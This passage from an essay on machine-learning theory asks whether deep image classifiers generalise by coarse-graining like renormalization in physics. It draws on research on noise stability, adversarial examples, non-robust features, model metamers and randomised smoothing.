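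Step 3 is doubtful even without a theory, because it mixes up two senses of "small". Adversarial changes are small in size, whereas coarse-graining removes detail that is small in extent. Brightening a whole photograph by one grey level is a very small change, but block averaging doesn't remove it. Suppose a classifier averages a CIFAR-10 photograph over blocks of 2 by 2 pixels and then applies a linear score with equal-sized weights to the 768 averages. This discards all detail finer than a block, but an attacker can still shift the four values behind each average together. The worst such change moves the score about 28 times as much as one with a random sign for each average, compared with 55 times for a linear score on the original 3,072 values. So a network's instability alone doesn't show which scale of detail it responds to.

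### Stability under typical noise

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, trained VGG-19, a 19-layer network, on CIFAR-10 to 92.45 per cent accuracy on held-out images. They added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer, at a tenth of that input's magnitude, and measured the resulting error at later layers. The error shrank rapidly from layer to layer.

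They measure this with the *noise sensitivity* of a layer, or a stack of layers, $M$ at an input $x$:

$$\psi(M,x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\frac{\|M(x+\eta\|x\|)-M(x)\|^2}{\|M(x)\|^2}\right]$$

If $M$ is a matrix and $\eta$ is standard Gaussian noise, this equals $\|M\|_F^2\|x\|^2/\|Mx\|^2$, where $\|M\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. For example, suppose $M$ acts on 100 numbers, stretching one direction tenfold and leaving the other 99 unchanged. Then $\|M\|_F^2 = 199$. If the input lies along the stretched direction, the signal grows tenfold, while the noise grows much less because it is spread over all 100 directions. Noise with 10 per cent of the input's length before $M$ is applied has about 1.4 per cent of the output's length afterwards.

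Arora and colleagues get from this stability to a generalisation bound as follows:

1. Before looking at the training data, fix $k$ random matrices $M_j$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$.
2. Replace each weight matrix $A$ by the $k$ numbers $\langle A, M_j\rangle$, the sums of the products of matching entries. An approximate copy is then $\hat A = \frac1k\sum_j \langle A,M_j\rangle M_j$.
3. The error in $\hat A$ behaves like Gaussian noise, so later layers shrink it. A fairly small $k$ therefore keeps the scores on the training images almost unchanged.
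4. Count the compressed networks. With $q$ parameters that can each take $r$ values there are $r^q$ of them, so the bound for finite classes applies with $\ln|H| = q\ln r$.

For $m$ training examples, the result is

$$\text{true risk of the compressed network} \le \text{margin error of the original} + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{q\ln r}{m}}\right)$$

The margin error is the fraction of training images on which the correct label's score does not exceed every other label's score by a chosen amount. The more a network attenuates noise, the smaller $q$ can be. The table shows their estimates for some layers of VGG-19, omitting constants and factors that depend on depth or grow logarithmically.

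| Layer | Actual parameters | Effective parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 |

The method compresses the later layers to between 1 and 3 per cent of their size but doesn't compress layers 4 and 6 at all. With millions of effective parameters and 50,000 images, the bound still can't guarantee a useful error rate, although the earlier bounds that Arora and colleagues compare it with are many orders of magnitude worse.

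A comparison of two networks supports their account better. They trained AlexNet once on the true CIFAR-10 labels and once on shuffled ones. Both networks fitted the training set perfectly, but the first scored 77.22 per cent on held-out images and the second 9.86 per cent. The layers of the network trained on true labels also attenuated noise more. Noise stability therefore distinguishes a network that generalises from one that has memorised, which the number of weights can't do.

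The guarantee covers only the compressed network, and Arora and colleagues left the original network for future work. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later extended the bounds to the original network.

*Why Unsupervised Deep Networks Generalize* interprets the small effective number of parameters in terms of renormalization. A model of a magnet can have infinitely many couplings, but only a few are relevant near a critical point, and the paper proposes that the same mechanism is at work in deep learning. As evidence, it reports that a trained RBM discards *high-momentum modes*, patterns that alternate over short distances. It also describes how to calculate the weights of an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input through a narrow middle layer, directly from the training data. The calculated network performed almost as well as a trained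 one, and using it as a starting point shortened training by a factor of 4 to 100.

These experiments test whether a network drops fine detail. But an autoencoder with a narrow middle layer does best by keeping the patterns with the most variance, which in photographs are the broad ones. Training a classifier doesn't reward this, because the classifier only has to get the label right. Arora and colleagues' result is about classifiers, but the detail it shows to be dispensable is mostly in the weights. A network whose weights tolerate rounding could still depend on fine detail in the image, such as the texture of fur.

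Stability under noise also does not protect against deliberately chosen changes. In the matrix example, a 10 per cent change to the input along the stretched direction changes the output by 10 per cent, about seven times as much as typical noise of the same length. The same gap appears in *neural operators*, networks that learn to solve the equations of physics. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026) describes experiments in which Roy and colleagues changed fewer than 1 per cent of such a network's input values. Chosen changes succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time, raising the network's relative error from about 1.5 per cent to between 37 and 63 per cent. Random changes of equal size almost never succeeded.

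Rejecting step 2 is therefore a good defence of a modest claim. Woodward allows conditional irrelevance to hold for almost all values of the detailed variables, and noise stability is evidence for something like that. Irrelevance of this kind is enough to explain good scores on typical photographs. The stronger claim, that the network doesn't use the detail at all, is still unsupported.

### Sensitive directions as relevant couplings

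Kenway (2018), in *Vulnerability of Deep Learning*, argues that a renormalization theory of networks should predict instability. He considers a stack of RBMs trained to classify inputs. For an input $x$, the units $h$ of layer $k$ have a probability distribution, which he writes like that of a magnet:

$$q_k(h \mid x) = \frac{e^{-H_x^{(k)}(h)}}{Z_x^{(k)}}, \qquad H_x^{(k)}(h) = \sum_\alpha g_\alpha^{(k)}\, O_\alpha(h)$$

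The operators $O_\alpha$ are the possible products of units in the layer, and the $g_\alpha^{(k)}$ are their couplings. The input fixes the couplings of the first layer, and each layer's couplings determine the next layer's.

Kenway's construction removes an obstacle that affects many versions of the analogy. A single image or pattern of spins has no couplings, so changing one pixel doesn't change a coupling. In Kenway's construction, however, an image fixes the couplings of the distribution over hidden units, so changing a pixel changes those couplings.

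He assumes that in a deep enough network the couplings converge to a fixed point, with a different one for each output. All the images that lead to the same output are then the counterpart of a universality class. Near a fixed point, each layer multiplies a deviation in a given direction by some factor $\Lambda$. With $\Lambda = 2$, a deviation of 0.001 grows to about 1 in ten layers, and with $\Lambda = 0.5$ it shrinks to about 0.000001. A direction with $\Lambda > 1$ corresponds to a relevant operator. An image with even a tiny deviation in such a direction can end up at the wrong fixed point, and the risk increases with depth.

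Kenway proposes a numerical test, adapted from a method for simulating magnets:

1. Feed in an image and sample the units of the upper layers many times.
2. Choose a set of operators, and estimate their averages and how they vary together, both within a layer and between adjacent layers.
3. Solve a set of linear equations for the matrix $\partial g^{(k+1)}_\alpha/\partial g^{(k)}_\beta$. Its eigenvalues are the factors $\Lambda$.
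4. If an eigenvalue exceeds 1, find the input direction that exploits it.

The last step uses the *Fisher information matrix* $F$. For a slight change $\delta$ to the image, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new output distributions is about $\frac12\sum_{ij}F_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j$. The eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which the output changes fastest.

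Kenway reports no results from the test. In a second paper, *Protection against Cloning for Deep Learning* (2018), Kenway says that a network's vulnerability depends on its task and number of layers, and warns that someone who copied the weights could use them to create adversarial data. No one appears to have published a run of the test on a modern network. One difficulty is that the units of most modern classifiers take definite values for a given image, so they have no spread-out distribution from which to estimate couplings. Kenway says that the approach extends easily to other networks, but to apply it to these classifiers, someone would first have to decide what randomness to add.

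The theory also has trouble explaining why deep networks classify ordinary photographs correctly. A fixed point with a relevant direction attracts only systems that have no deviation along it, which is why an experimenter has to tune a magnet's temperature to reach the critical point. If the fixed point for "cat" had a relevant direction, a deep network should misclassify most cats, unless ordinary photographs deviated very little along that direction. With $\Lambda = 2$ and ten layers, their deviations would have to be well below 0.001. Photographs may have this property, but the theory doesn't imply that they do.

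Kenway says that a network without relevant operators will misclassify only images that are ambiguous even to people. This is true only if the trained network's probabilities are close to the correct ones for altered images as well as typical ones. Training on typical images doesn't ensure that, so the boundary between two stable fixed points could run through clear pictures of cats.

Part of the proposal doesn't need renormalization. We can calculate the most sensitive input direction from a network's derivatives, and *Beyond Uniform Sampling* describes a diagnostic for neural operators based on how quickly sensitivity falls off from the strongest direction to the weaker ones. Kenway adds the prediction that, close to a fixed point, each layer multiplies the sensitivity by the same factor. If measurements confirmed this, step 3 would fail for a stated reason, and we could calculate which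 changes the network ignores without first testing how they affect its outputs.

### Features that predict well and break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that adversarial changes work because they alter patterns that really do predict the label. A feature, in their sense, is any function $f$ from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, and robustly useful if it stays correlated after the worst allowed change:

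$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

The neuron in the earlier example separates two classes using a strong feature, in which the class means differ by 1, and a faint one, in which they differ by 0.1. Suppose an attacker can move each feature by 0.1.

| Feature | Variance within a class | Usefulness | Usefulness after the attack |
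| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 1 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Faint | 0.001 | 0.85 | −0.85 |

The faint feature predicts the label better, so ordinary training favours it, but the attack reverses its correlation with the label. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust.

To show that real data sets contain features of this kind, they chose a target class for each training image, altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with wrong labels. They then trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on unaltered test images.

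| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, a reduced ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most striking result is in the last row, where the network was right on 43.7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images, more than four times the rate of guessing. Suppose the rule labels every cat in the training set "deer". A network that relied on what people recognise in a picture of a cat would then call the cats in the test set deer. The network must therefore have learned from the slight alterations, and what it learned also holds for untouched photographs.

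The patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' alterations also occur in real photographs, or they would not have helped on the test set. This undermines one possible defence of the noise-stability reply. Batterman and Woodward mention the hypothesis that the information needed for classification lies on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images. A defender could say that adversarial changes move images off this surface and so give no evidence about real photographs.

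Gabriel Goh objected that some visible features might leak into the relabelled images. Ilyas and colleagues report that he traced a small part of the accuracy to this leakage when the target labels were random. When a fixed rule sets the labels, visible features point to the wrong class, so leakage should lower accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn to classify anything. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, since they claim only that useful non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability.

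In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common the two kinds are. They trained four copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether an adversarial image made for the original also changed the copies' average output. If it did, they inferred that the alteration used a feature of the data. If the average hardly changed, they called the example a *bug* of that particular network. Bugs made up a sizeable share of the successful examples when the allowed change was very small, but larger attacks mostly used features. Bugs were also easier to undo. Flipping, cropping, slightly rotating or recolouring the image restored the original label for about 86 per cent of examples designed not to transfer, whereas ordinary adversarial images kept the wrong label about 95 per cent of the time.

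The bugs resemble the leftover weights of the linear network, which differ at random from one training run to the next. Predictive features can't explain them, so some instability remains that only a change in training could remove. Adversarial training reduces it. Crawford and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks resisted bugs well and failed mainly when changes were large enough to alter predictive features.

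The converse experiment has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set restricted to the features of an adversarially trained network, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this with changes of up to 8/255, robust accuracy was 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for adversarial training. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that remain in the supposedly robust images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues conclude instead that the data are not the only source of vulnerability.

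Li and colleagues also question whether the non-robust features are "real". They trained networks on images containing only one kind of feature, using ordinary labels and also three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. They tested how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, relative to training on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the worst result over the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts specific to one way of training. These features still predict labels, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues need. But the results suggest that the features a network keeps depend on its training task, and that photographs have no single coarse description that every network will find.

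Fragile features can also be familiar to us. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small, predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner treats the inscrutable features as a problem about scientific reasoning. They might be real regularities that people can't perceive, or artefacts of the way deep networks process data. Artefacts can be useful too. Lens flare, for instance, comes from the camera, but we can use it to work out where the light was. We can't tell from a good test score which kind of feature a network has found, because both kinds can predict well on images from the same source. We would have to test whether the feature still predicts well when the cameras and the processing change.

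A defender of the coarse-graining explanation can accept that the network keeps fragile features and discards everything else, but then has to give up the familiar story in which the outline of the cat survives and the texture of the fur drops out. Greenspan and colleagues distinguish an implicit cutoff, the limit of detail that a network reaches through training, from an explicit one that an analyst imposes. If the explanation refers to the implicit cutoff, someone has to identify that cutoff independently of the network's outputs, because otherwise the explanation amounts to "the network ignores whatever it ignores."

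### Discarding too much

A network can also ignore things that matter. The table sets out the possibilities when we replace one image with another.

| | Network's output stays the same | Network's output changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People see the same object | Harmless loss of detail | Adversarial example |
| People see a different object, or none | Excessive invariance | Correct response |

In 2019, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues studied the lower left case with a network they could run backwards. Its final layer contains the class scores and a long list of further numbers, which together determine the image exactly. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from a second and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. Jacobsen and colleagues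 attribute this to the usual training loss, which doesn't reward a network for using further evidence once it can predict the label.

Any classifier that loses information must give some pairs of different images the same scores. Classifier A, for example, gives a photograph of a cat the same score as a plain grey square with the same mean. The worrying finding is that a network that performs well on tests can give identical scores to clear pictures of different objects.

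In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues also examined the inner layers. They began with noise and adjusted it until a network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for a natural image or sound. They call the result a *model metamer*, after the term for physically different colours that look identical. People should have recognised the metamers if the network had discarded only what people discard, but they often couldn't recognise those from late layers at all. Changes to the networks, including adversarial training, made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did. Other networks also had trouble recognising a given network's metamers, so each network seems to discard some information that it could keep and still do the task.

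These results fit the idea that networks coarse-grain heavily, but count against the idea that they generalise by discarding details that really are unimportant. The details changed in a metamer can be conditionally irrelevant to the network's output, since the coarse variables and the label stay the same, yet still affect the correct label. Making a network more stable can worsen the problem. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to images that led people to classify them differently, while classifiers trained to resist small changes kept their original answers.

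### A guarantee from averaging

*Randomised smoothing* shows what a reason for irrelevance can look like. Take any classifier $f$ and an image $x$. Make many copies of the image, add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to every value of each copy, and let $f$ label them all. The smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label. If that label has probability $p > \frac12$ among the noisy copies, then no change to the image of Euclidean length less than

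$$R = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $s = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this radius in 2019.

The proof asks how far $p$ can fall when we move the image by $\delta$. The noisy copies move with it, so some of them leave the region where $f$ gives the original label. Among all regions with the same starting probability $p$, the one that loses most has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, at a distance of $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the image. In that worst case the probability after the move is

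$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{s}\Big)$$

This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\| < s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so the most frequent label can't change. The argument needs no assumption about the weights of $f$, about how it was trained, or about the statistics of photographs. It specifies an averaging operation and derives which differences between images the operation makes harmless. In that respect it is closer to the calculation for magnets than anything that defenders of the coarse-graining explanation offer for ordinary classifiers. (It averages over neighbouring images, however, and not over neighbouring pixels.)

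The guarantee has drawbacks. Noise of 0.5 moves a typical value by about 128 grey levels, so $f$ must learn from very grainy pictures and loses accuracy. Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and their guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. On ImageNet, their classifier correctly labelled 49 per cent of the test images with a guarantee for changes up to length 0.5. The radius is also small compared with the noise. A change of length 1.16, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, is less than one grey level per value.

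The earlier linear classifier of that size, which a change of one grey level per value could fool, illustrates the last point. With $s = 0.5$, it keeps its label on 99.5 per cent of noisy copies, which gives a guaranteed radius of 1.29. The change that fools it has length 1.52. Averaging hasn't made this classifier more robust, because the smoothed version of a linear classifier gives the same labels as the original.

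Smoothing doesn't explain why ordinary networks work, because an ordinary network labels the image once and takes no average. The theorem allows $f$ itself to be wrong arbitrarily close to $x$, as long as the noise seldom lands on its errors. Goodfellow and colleagues' control experiment showed that training on noisy images without averaging the answers isn't enough either.
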